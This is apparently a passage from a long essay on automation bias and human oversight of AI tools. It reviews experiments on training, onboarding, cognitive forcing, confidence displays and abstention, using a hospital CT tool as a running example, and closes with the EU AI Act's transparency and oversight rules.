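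The Berlin group had already run the reverse experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise. Students who saw false diagnoses during training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures might occur, but they didn't check the system more often when the aid reported nothing.

So practice helped only with the function that had failed. A hospital that wants clinicians to catch both a CT tool's false flags and its missed bleeds should let them practise on examples of each. False flags are easier to collect, because a clinician who rejects one can report it at once, while a missed bleed can be collected only if someone finds it later. But missed bleeds are probably more valuable for training, since Skitka's lesson on automation bias had no detectable effect on omission errors, whereas practice with missed alarms reduced them sharply.

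Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for people to distinguish between an aid's functions in this way. Muir and Moray had earlier found that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another. If that had happened here, the students would have become more suspicious of every function, including the one that had given them no reason for doubt. The drawback is that training may not protect people from a type of error it leaves out.

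### Looking at a reading without taking it in

About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the information that refuted it. They may have seen the contradiction and trusted the aid more than the readings, or they may have looked at the readings without taking them in.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested these explanations. In the first experiment, 18 students followed the aid's first false diagnosis, and 11 of them had checked everything they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error had spent much longer on each reading than when the aid was right, while those who followed it hadn't slowed down.

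In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them hadn't checked all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the screen had shown a much lower flow. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

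Professionals can make the same mistake. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at their flight management system's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong.

A hospital therefore can't judge a course by whether clinicians open the scan afterwards, because someone who clicks through every image as the course told her to may not be checking any of them. An instructor could occasionally ask trainees what they saw, as the researchers did.

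### How long does one failure have an effect?

The second experiment mainly tested how an earlier failure affects people. All 88 students had passed a 45-minute skills test and had been told to always cross-check the aid. For half of them, chosen at random, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was false. The aid then gave everyone five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a false one at the end.

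| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The totals suggest that one failure early in the session prevented most commission errors at the end, but the evidence is not very strong. Manzey and colleagues report a p-value below 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives about 0.05. If one more student with an earlier failure had followed the false diagnosis, the result would not have been statistically significant on either test.

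In the table, the earlier failure made a difference of six students to none after five correct diagnoses, but only three to two after 20, which took about two hours. The numbers are too small to show whether the benefit faded or lasted.

Over the two hours, students who had experienced an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap did not narrow significantly, and they didn't take measurably longer to decide. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure, then slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses. If the researchers had measured only trust, they might have concluded that the failure no longer affected the students.

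*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports this same experiment, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Two hours is also very short. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months or years at work, and that researchers have to compress them into a few hours in a laboratory.

Whether people keep checking may also depend on how easy checking is. In the first experiment, students checked nearly everything necessary for simple faults. They checked less for complex faults, especially if their aid carried out the repair itself. Checking those faults meant intervening in the system and watching what happened. A clinician who has seen a false flag may keep glancing at highlighted spots, which is quick, but she may not keep rereading whole scans after seeing a missed bleed.

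### Debugging a model as training

Suspicion was useful on the spacecraft because a suspicious student could check the readings to find out who was right. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested exposure to a model's failures on a task without such readings. Participants judged whether a hotel review came from a real guest or from someone who had never stayed there. They first decided alone, then saw an AI's verdict with highlights on the ten words that had influenced it most, according to LIME, and made a final decision.

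Some of the 234 participants first practised by debugging the AI. They saw eight reviews with the AI's verdict and highlights, and half of the verdicts were wrong. They corrected any highlights that seemed wrong and said whether the verdict was correct. Afterwards they learned whether they had been right about the verdict and which highlights they had missed.

The practice made people rely on the AI less, but it didn't make their reliance more appropriate. He and colleagues had expected it to help people rely on the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. They suggest that people who saw the AI's weaknesses early underestimated it, and that some also overestimated their own ability.

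The difference from the Berlin results makes sense, because someone who doubts the model's verdict on a review can only reread the review, and people find fake reviews hard to recognise.

The feedback on the highlights may also have taught the wrong lesson. He and colleagues corrected the highlights by hand to match their guidelines for spotting fake reviews. For example, a participant who left "Hotel" marked as a sign of deception learned that the word is usually neutral. But LIME highlights are meant to show what the model used. If the model did treat "Hotel" as a sign of deception, the original highlight was accurate, and the feedback taught the participant what a good model would do instead of what this one did. That might help her judge reviews, but it doesn't teach her where this model fails.

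The high share of errors during practice could be another problem. Suppose an operator has a d' of 1, so she has some ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. If half of the outputs are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her best threshold accepts 69% of right outputs and 31% of wrong ones. If she keeps this threshold for a model that is wrong only 5% of the time, then out of 1,000 outputs she catches 35 of the 50 wrong ones but rejects 293 right ones. She would do worse than someone who accepted everything, unless she could correctly settle most of the cases she rejected herself.

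Trainers can't avoid this problem by copying the real error rate. If a CT tool is wrong once in 200 scans, a trainee would need about 1,000 scans to see five errors. Errors have to be more frequent in practice than in real work, so trainees also need to know the real rate. In the Berlin experiment with missed alarms, the aid missed two of ten faults in practice and two of 14 in the test, so the students' experience in practice was a fairly good guide to the test, but few hospital tools fail that often.

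### Teaching people where a model fails

The students in Berlin learned that the aid could fail, but they couldn't learn when, because its failures had no pattern. Machine-learning models often have weak spots, such as images from one type of camera or questions on one topic. Onboarding teaches people where a particular model is reliable and where it isn't before they start to use it. People who know the weak spots can doubt the outputs there without doubting all of them.

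The difficulty is choosing what to teach, since a large dataset may contain thousands of possible lessons. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, start with a simple description of the user. For each case, she either lets the model decide or decides for herself:

final decision = the model's answer if r = 1, her own answer if r = 0

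Here r stands for her rule about when to defer to the model. She starts with her own rule, such as deferring whenever she feels unsure. Each time she studies a teaching example, she learns what to do in similar cases and keeps her old rule in all other cases. This assumption comes from research in which people seem to decide by recalling similar past experiences.

The method needs a set of cases with known answers and an estimate of how often the person would get each one right without the model. The person should defer to the model on a case if its expected error is no larger than hers. The algorithm searches for the example and surrounding region of similar cases where learning the right action would most reduce her total errors. It adds this example to the lesson, updates its prediction of her behaviour, and searches again.

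Here is an invented case. A clinician currently accepts everything her CT tool outputs, and the hospital has 200 old scans with confirmed diagnoses.

| Scans | Tool is right | Clinician alone is right | Gain if she learns to decide for herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from the older scanner | 24 | 34 | +10 |
| 20 of patients after brain surgery | 11 | 18 | +7 |
| 140 others | 133 | 119 | −14 |

The first lesson would be about the older scanner and the next about surgery. The clinician should keep accepting the tool's output for the remaining scans, although it will sometimes be wrong. If she already ignored the tool on scans taken after surgery, the algorithm would skip that lesson because it wouldn't help. A list of the model's weaknesses wouldn't show which lessons she needs, because it doesn't account for what she can do and what she already does.

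The algorithm requires most of the cases in a region to share the same best action, and the researchers can set how large that share must be. If all of them share it, there is a mathematical guarantee. Let L₀ be the person's errors with no lesson, L* her errors after the best possible lesson with a given number of examples, and L her errors after the algorithm's lesson with the same number. Then

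L ≤ (1 − 1/e) L* + (1/e) L₀

where e is about 2.718. If she makes 30 errors without a lesson and the best lesson would leave ten, the algorithm's lesson leaves at most about 17. In other words, it achieves at least 63% of the possible improvement. But this applies to an imaginary learner who remembers every example and applies it to exactly the right cases.

### Half of the trainees drew the right lesson

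Real people are less reliable. Mozannar and colleagues tested the method with 150 online workers who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The researchers simulated the AI so that they knew what people should learn. It was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. In the onboarding group, workers answered nine questions and saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after each. They then saw two contrasting examples and some typical words from the region, and wrote a rule in their own words.

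Only 25 of the 50 workers in this group wrote the right rules. Others wrote, for example, that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was actually good at questions about musicians. In a group trained with LIME highlights, 14 of 50 got the rules right.

The main test compared workers who had the onboarding training with workers who had none. Only the untrained workers could see the AI's answer before choosing whether to use it. The two groups scored about the same, 58.2 and 57.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. Seeing the answer gave the untrained workers a big advantage, but the result is still no direct evidence that people would do better with the training in normal use.

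Trained workers who wrote the right rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for those who didn't. The rules don't necessarily explain the gap, because careful readers may be better both at writing rules and at answering questions. Even workers with the right rules often failed to apply them. When they let the AI answer, its answers scored 53.4, compared with its average of 46.7 over all the questions. So they chose questions for the AI only slightly better than random selection would have, and the difference could well be due to chance. They could consult their notes during the test, so forgetting can't fully explain this.

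### Road images and exam questions

Since so many people had failed to work out the rules, the next version gave them the rules in words. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, first recorded how people performed with and without the model. They then looked for regions where people relied on the model too much or too little. The value of a region N is

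G(N) = Σ over cases i in N of [ loss if she acts as before − loss if she follows the lesson ]

Software finds the regions by converting each image or question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. A region is the area around a point in the embedding space. The algorithm rejects regions that are too small, too large or of too little value, and penalises those that mix cases requiring different actions.

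A language model then describes each region. In one example, the images showed empty highways at night, but the first description didn't mention that they were empty. The software searched for images that matched the description but were outside the region, and found a busy city street. It also searched for images inside the region that matched the description poorly. Given these counterexamples, the language model added that the highways were free of traffic.

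Trainees first received a card with general facts about the model, including its overall accuracy. In each lesson, they judged an example with the model's help and learned whether they and the model had been right. They then read a description of the region, the recommended action, and figures on how well people and the model did there. They could also look through other images from the region. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

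In one experiment, participants had to say whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| Accuracy | Road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with model, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

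On road images, the lessons increased accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. This is more impressive than a fall in overreliance, because people couldn't have achieved it just by trusting the model more or less. Someone who accepted every output would have scored 79.0%, about the same as someone who ignored them all. To reach 82.6%, people had to get better at choosing when to use the model or at seeing traffic lights in blurred photos.

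The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody tested the trained participants without the model. Another group practised on examples chosen by a different method and got feedback but no descriptions of regions. Its accuracy was 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues argue that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the benefit of their method, since this group's improvement wasn't statistically significant. But the 2.2-point gap between the two trained groups could easily be due to chance too. Part of the benefit may have come from practice with feedback, regardless of what the lessons taught.

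The lessons didn't help with exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues attribute this partly to the model being 20 points more accurate than people, which leaves few kinds of question on which people should overrule it. They also point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often included statements that it couldn't answer the question, so people already had a good signal of when to doubt it. Everyone had also seen the card, including the people without lessons.

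This suggests that onboarding helps most when the person and the model are about equally good but make different mistakes, and that the benefit may shrink as models improve unless people have information the model lacks. A clinician who has examined the patient has such information, but a person answering an exam question works from the same text as the model.

An operator must also be able to recognise a weak spot without knowing the right answer. The card for the road images listed the model's accuracy as 86% on images with no traffic lights, 62% on images with one to four, and 90% on images with more than five. Someone looking for a traffic light can hardly use these figures. The card's figure of 83% for images without cars is more useful, because cars are easier to see. Likewise, an operator can choose which unflagged scans to recheck after learning that a tool does badly on scans from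 the older scanner, but not after learning that it misses small bleeds.

### Practice during ordinary work

An onboarding lesson happens only once, and an operator may then go months without noticing an error. Reliance drills continue the practice during everyday work. In a drill, the organisation deliberately shows an operator a wrong output, checks whether she catches it, and tells her afterwards.

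The operator in the earlier example receives 40 outputs a day from a model that is wrong once in 200. If the hospital adds one planted error a day, the share of wrong outputs rises from 0.5% to about 3%, so each check is about six times as likely to find an error. The hospital knows the right answer to a planted error in advance, so it can give the operator feedback immediately, whereas feedback on a real error may come weeks later or never.

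Drills would also measure performance. After 50 planted errors, the hospital could estimate the share of such errors the operator accepts to within about 14 percentage points. It would also need to measure how often the operator accepts correct outputs.

The Berlin results suggest that a hospital should plant missed bleeds as well as false flags, by hiding a flag that the tool had correctly raised. This is riskier than planting a false flag, because a clinician who overlooks the bleed may send the patient home. Someone would have to step in before the error could affect treatment, and the delay itself might do harm. Using old scans would be safer, but staff might recognise them as tests. Planted errors can also mislead people if they don't resemble the tool's real ones. For example, practice at spotting absurd flags teaches a clinician little about the calcium deposits that the tool mistakes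 for blood.

### From students to professionals

The people in these experiments were mostly engineering students and online workers. Radiologists and pilots know much more about their tasks, which should help them judge an output they doubt, but they also have stronger habits and less spare time. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after a lesson on automation bias, but Mosier's professional aircrews didn't measurably improve. Practice with a model's failures could also help students more than professionals.

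Even people with professional knowledge need some kind of training. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Correct advice led to more correct decisions, but wrong advice made the pilots do worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The experiment didn't test whether seeing the aid fail beforehand would have protected them.

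It is also unclear whether training transfers to new situations. In the Wikipedia experiment, the nine lessons didn't cover two of the 11 topics. When trained workers let the AI answer, its answers scored 51.4 on the topics they had studied and 43.0 on the others. This would fit with people learning only what the lessons covered, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Together with the Berlin results, it is a reason to assume that operators will be unprepared for errors they haven't practised.

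Little is known about retention. The onboarding experiments tested people right after the lessons, and the longest test in Berlin lasted about two hours. A hospital that wanted to know when to repeat its course would have to test its own staff after a few months. Displaying the lesson next to each output, so that people didn't have to remember it, did not improve accuracy when Mozannar and colleagues tried it on road images. Trained participants were right 79.9% of the time with the reminders and 82.6% without them.

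### When the model changes

Onboarding teaches people about one version of a model. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag assume the model stays fixed, and note that a person's understanding has to change whenever the model does. In practice, developers update models regularly, and an update can correct old errors while introducing new ones.

Suppose a clinician uses an AI tool to help her read 100 CT scans from an old scanner and 100 from a new one. She has learned to accept the tool's output on scans from the new scanner and to use her own judgment on scans from the old one, where she is right 80% of the time. The tool's vendor then releases an update.

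| Correct out of 200 scans | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, old scanner | 60 | 92 |
| Tool alone, new scanner | 95 | 90 |
| Tool alone, total | 155 | 182 |
| Clinician who follows her original lesson | 80 + 95 = 175 | 80 + 90 = 170 |

The tool has become much better overall, but the clinician's results are slightly worse than before the update because she still applies a lesson that was correct when she learned it. She ignores the tool where it has improved and accepts its output where it has declined. Someone who never took the course and accepted every output would now get 182 right, which is more than she does.

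She may not notice this from experience. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback on their performance while the reliability of an automated aid changed. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability and didn't follow the later changes. Most clinicians get slower and less complete feedback. If she no longer looks at the tool's output for scans from the old scanner, she also rarely sees evidence that it has improved on them.

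The continued checking in the Berlin experiment has the same disadvantage. It is useful while the aid can still fail in the same way, but an operator may keep checking for a fault that the developer has fixed and have less time to look for new ones.

To update the lesson, the hospital would have to run the new version on its old scans and find the weak regions again. It could reuse its records of how often clinicians are right without the tool, provided their skills haven't changed. But the algorithm also needs data on how they currently use the tool, which reflects what they learned from the previous course. The most valuable new lesson might be that the old scanner is no longer a problem.

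Retraining everyone after each update would be expensive, and a small update may not change the lesson. A hospital could first compare the two versions on the same scans and retrain staff only if the recommended action has changed for some group of patients. The vendor would have to announce updates and give the hospital time to test them. If an update arrives without notice, clinicians will keep applying what they learned about the old model.

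## What can changes to the display or the task do that training cannot?

A course on a model's weak spots goes out of date when the vendor updates the model, but the vendor can change everyone's display in the same update. The operator also sees the display while she is deciding, when she may have forgotten a lesson from six months ago. The display can make her think before she accepts an output, or give her information about that particular output.

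### Deciding before seeing the output

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine. This method interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis or a requirement to rule out an alternative. They cite medical research in which such measures improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did.

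In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements with explanations, but in a quarter of the meals it chose the wrong ingredient to replace. In the first of three forcing designs, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately, and a sixth design had no AI.

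| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, and it seems to have improved discrimination too. The first two rows imply that people accepted about 72% of the right suggestions with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. That gives a d' of roughly 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it. If forcing had only made people more suspicious, they would have accepted about 57% of the right suggestions. These values are estimates from rounded averages.

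Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people gained 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but lost about five on the rest. They still did much worse on the AI's errors than people who had no AI, and their overall accuracy of 57% was well below the 75% they could have scored by copying every suggestion.

Forcing has drawbacks. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 40 outputs takes 20 minutes a day, and an operator who must decide first has to do the whole task herself, which removes much of the reason for buying the tool. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues stress a correlation between liking a system less and doing better when it was wrong. Part of that correlation may arise because people who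 notice errors have a reason to like the system less.

They also conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correctly identified ingredients from 8% to 29% among these people and from 9% to 26% among the others, nearly the same gain. The gap was clearer when the replacement also had to be right, with the share rising from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second.

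A forced delay makes sense on either of two accounts of how people respond to AI. Buçinca and colleagues think people form a general impression of an AI and then follow it out of habit. A delay interrupts that habit. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. During a delay, operators can't accept the output yet, so they lose no time by thinking about the case.

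A display can also show only part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a graph and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, but it matters just as much whether people kept accepting the correct ones.

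The choice of design matters in a hospital, even though Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the designs. A clinician who reads the CT scan before seeing the tool's output has looked for a bleed even if the tool then flags nothing. Deciding first should therefore reduce omission errors, although the meal experiment didn't test this. Skitka's lesson on automation bias did not reduce them. Advice on request could increase omission errors, because the tool can't alert a clinician who sees no reason to ask.

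The effect of forcing may also wear off, and the meal experiment, which took about 15 minutes, was too short to rule that out. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 47 people judged professions from 50 short biographies with an AI's help. Some did all 50 in one sitting, and others did ten short sessions with breaks of at least an hour. In both groups, people relied more on wrong advice and decided faster as they went on. That AI used no forcing, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect of forcing fades.

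### Disclaimers, highlights and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three changes to a language model's advice. The 400 online participants answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing advice from GPT-4o, so all groups already had one form of cognitive forcing. GPT-4o's advice was right half the time on the logic questions.

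One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The third saw an argument or calculation that led to an answer without stating it.

| Logic questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
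| Answer not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

These figures cover only cases where the person and the model initially disagreed. The highlights reduced acceptance of right and wrong advice by similar amounts, so they mostly made people more suspicious of advice in general. With the reminder, people accepted more right advice and less wrong advice. Puppart and Aru's statement that reminders reduce overreliance and underreliance is based on this result, which came from only two questions and did not recur with the jars. It was also the only significant improvement in a dozen comparisons of this kind, so it may be due to chance. None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy.

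Leaving out the answer seems to have backfired in the jar task. If following advice means moving more than halfway towards it, people given ordinary advice followed 80% of the helpful estimates and 61% of the unhelpful ones. When people had to do the last calculation themselves, they followed 45% of each, so they didn't distinguish helpful from unhelpful advice (d' = 0). They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took for their first answer. Many may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth doing, whatever the quality of the advice.

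The highlights show why an uncertainty display can fail even when it accurately reflects the model's probabilities. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words or parts of words. Bo and colleagues coloured a word deep red if the model had given it less than about a 37% chance. But a word can get a low probability because the model's probability is split between "bleed" and "haemorrhage", which are two ways to phrase the same diagnosis. Someone who reads red as "probably false" will then doubt a correct sentence because of its wording. Only the group with highlights rated the advice as significantly less accurate than the group with ordinary advice did.

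### A traffic light for each recommendation

A reminder to verify looks the same next to every answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific cue in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had AI training, but wrong advice had still misled some physicians with such training in the same researchers' earlier trial.

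The trial showed physicians in the treatment group ChatGPT's general accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a rating of the particular recommendation, displayed as a number and a traffic light. According to the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the software averages confidence ratings for the recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which is also the model that gave the advice. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

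The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising for a cue that takes seconds to read, but the interval is wide and includes a benefit too small to matter much.

The gain is an average over sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't establish that physicians were better at telling the two apart. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those. But half of the advice was wrong, and at that rate physicians can raise their average score even by rejecting more advice indiscriminately. Suppose a physician gets 100 points for accepting right advice, 0 for accepting wrong advice and 60 for working alone. If she rejects one more recommendation of each kind, she gains 60 points on the wrong one and loses 40 on the right one. With a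 tool that is rarely wrong, the same indiscriminate rejection would lower her score.

As in the group's earlier trial, the score also measures more than the diagnosis. Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial records, lists up to 18 points for the most likely diagnosis and further points for the reasoning and next steps. A physician who saw a red light may have scored higher by writing a fuller answer, without changing her diagnosis.

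Even so, the traffic light has an advantage over a warning or a general course because it gives the physician new evidence about whether a particular recommendation is right. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Orange or green | 40 | 810 | 5% |
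| No light | 100 | 900 | 10% |

With the light, a physician who has time to check 150 recommendations can find 60 errors. If she picks them at random, she will find about 15. General training may teach her to check more carefully, but it can't teach her which recommendations to check. Onboarding can, if she remembers the model's weak spots and recognises them. The light marks the recommendations for her, including in cases that no lesson covered.

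### When the rating models share an error

The light is only as reliable as the models behind it. Suppose each of the three raters misses one wrong recommendation in five. If their failures were independent, all three would miss less than 1% of the wrong recommendations. If they always missed the same ones, that figure would be 20%, and the second and third raters would add nothing. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they might well make the same mistake about a rare disease. The adviser's ratings of its own answers are especially doubtful, since whatever led it to give a wrong answer may also lead it to rate that answer highly.

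Requiring 100% certainty for a green light gives some protection. If three raters are all 95% sure of a wrong diagnosis, the light is orange, and the physician still has a warning to be careful. But most of the correct recommendations may also be orange, in which case she learns to ignore the warning.

The trial probably made the raters' task easier, because researchers had inserted the errors into the recommendations. GPT-5.1 might readily rate as doubtful a mistake that it would never have made. An error it makes on its own was plausible to it, and may be plausible to the other models too. A better test would use the adviser's real mistakes and report how often each colour appeared next to them.

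If the raters share an error, the physician may be worse off than with no light, because three confident models are likely to be more persuasive than one, just as agreement between two assessments persuaded the used-car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' study. A hospital could reduce this risk by including evidence that doesn't come from a language model, such as a check of the patient's lab values against the proposed diagnosis.

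### Models that state their uncertainty or abstain

A model can also report its own confidence. Zhang notes that this has repeatedly helped people adjust how much they rely on the model, but that models can be wrong with high confidence. Developers therefore try to calibrate these confidence scores, so that outputs marked "80%" are right 80% of the time. Calibration isn't enough, because the scores also have to be lower when the model is wrong. A model that is right in 90% of cases and marks every output "90%" is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone find the 10% that are wrong.

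Displaying an AI's confidence can't help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones if the confidence numbers aren't informative, and people may follow the numbers anyway, as the fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study did. In the meal experiment, one of the ordinary designs showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, and people did no better with that design than with the explanation alone.

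A model that abstains goes further and withholds its output when it is likely to be wrong. This changes which errors reach the operator but doesn't make her any better at recognising them. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and withholds 20 outputs, including seven of the wrong ones. The operator then sees three errors in 80 outputs and must decide the other 20 cases herself. The model would have been right in 13 of those 20, so if she accepts every output she sees, the pair does better than the model alone only if she gets at least 14 right. The model was also confident in the three remaining errors, and she now has less reason to look for them.

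Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people respond to an AI's advice when it sometimes abstains from giving any. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained. People who considered themselves experts accepted more advice from the AI that sometimes abstained, while other participants tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to having fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own judgement.

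This study tested only whether participants accepted advice. The AI abstained at random and its advice was always sound, so participants had no errors to catch. Accepting more advice helps experts who ignore good advice, and the researchers found exploratory evidence that experts' decisions became more accurate. But the experts became more receptive to an AI whose abstentions were unrelated to the quality of its advice. If a real model abstained in the wrong cases, the same response could increase overreliance.

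Abstentions need particular care in tools that raise alarms. When the CT tool abstains, the screen must look different from when it finds no bleed. If the screen is blank in both cases, a clinician may take an abstention to mean that there is no bleed.

### Support before the recommendation

With all these measures, the operator has to accept or reject a finished answer. Zhang proposes changing the task instead, so that the system supports the steps leading to a decision and offers a recommendation only towards the end, if at all.

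The proposal comes partly from research with airline pilots. In an initial study, Zhang interviewed four professional pilots, who were less worried about AI being a black box than about whether it could handle unusual situations where they might have to depart from normal procedures. Pilots in a later study said they wouldn't trust an AI's recommendations blindly, but they also didn't want to have to question each one. Zhang argues that a recommendation adds to pilots' work, because they must reason backwards from an answer they had no part in producing while still dealing with the original problem.

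Zhang explored the alternative with diversions, in which the crew must choose another airport to land at. If the system opens with "divert to airport B", the crew must work out which conditions the recommendation took into account, and whether they included a passenger's need for a hospital. A system that supports the crew's decision process might instead show early in the flight that fog is forming at B, and later compare the runways at the airports the crew is considering. An explanation would then describe how this information is relevant to what the crew is trying to do, rather than how the model works.

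This could help pilots catch errors, because they can check a weather warning against a weather report more easily than a complete recommendation. They would also think about the options before seeing the system's recommendation, as in the forcing design where people answer first. But Zhang's studies of alternatives were mostly qualitative, and pilots' opinions don't measure how well they tell right information from wrong. We would need to know how often crews act on each at every step. An early mistake might be especially harmful if it rules out the best airport before anyone compares the options.

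The approach also needs time. A crew with an hour of fuel can build up a decision step by step, but a Patriot crew facing an apparent missile can't.

### What the operator still has to know

Most of these measures depend on the operator's skill in the task itself. Deciding first helps a radiologist because her own reading gives her something to compare with the output. Someone who can't read the scan will guess, and then probably drop the guess. In another of Zhang's experiments, with 200 people, explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but became less effective as the decisions got harder. Abstention requires even more skill, because the operator must handle alone the cases that are hard for the model. If routine use of AI weakens unaided skill, as the colonoscopy study suggests, a hospital that relies on abstention will also have to keep its doctors in practice.

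A delay or a reminder requires little knowledge of AI. Advice on request requires the operator to know when she needs help, and an uncertainty display requires her to know what the number refers to. She could learn that in a few minutes, along with how often the model is wrong when its stated confidence is high. The step-by-step approach relies mainly on professional training, because pilots must already know how to choose an airport to use information about one.

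The traffic light trial doesn't show whether the light's effect depends on training, because every physician in it had completed at least ten hours of instruction on language models, including practice in evaluating their answers. An untrained physician might benefit just as much from a red light, or might stop thinking after seeing an orange one. A trial could settle this by assigning physicians to four groups that get the course, the light, both or neither, and reporting results separately for sound and flawed recommendations.

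## What do regulators require operators to understand?

Regulators have had to write their rules without waiting for such trials. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed about what operators should understand. It places duties on the provider, usually the company that develops an AI system, and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For the CT tool, these are the vendor and the hospital. The vendor has to make it possible for the clinician to understand the tool, and the hospital has to choose people with suitable training. The clinician herself has no duty under the Act to understand it.

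Most of these duties concern high-risk systems. An annex to the Act lists some high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification. The category also includes AI in certain products that need an outside safety assessment, so it will cover many medical tools.

### Transparency and oversight in the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). If a system gives a scan a score of 0.83, interpreting it could mean knowing that the score is the probability of a bleed, or knowing why the scan got that score. *Recital 72*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, presents the requirement as a response to the opacity of some AI systems and states that deployers should understand how a system works, but this doesn't settle which meaning applies.

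The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to several parts of Article 13. A vendor might therefore add a heat map to comply. But Article 13 doesn't mention faithfulness, so a heat map might seem to satisfy it even if the map would look the same after the network was scrambled.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system while it is in use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables them to:

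- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
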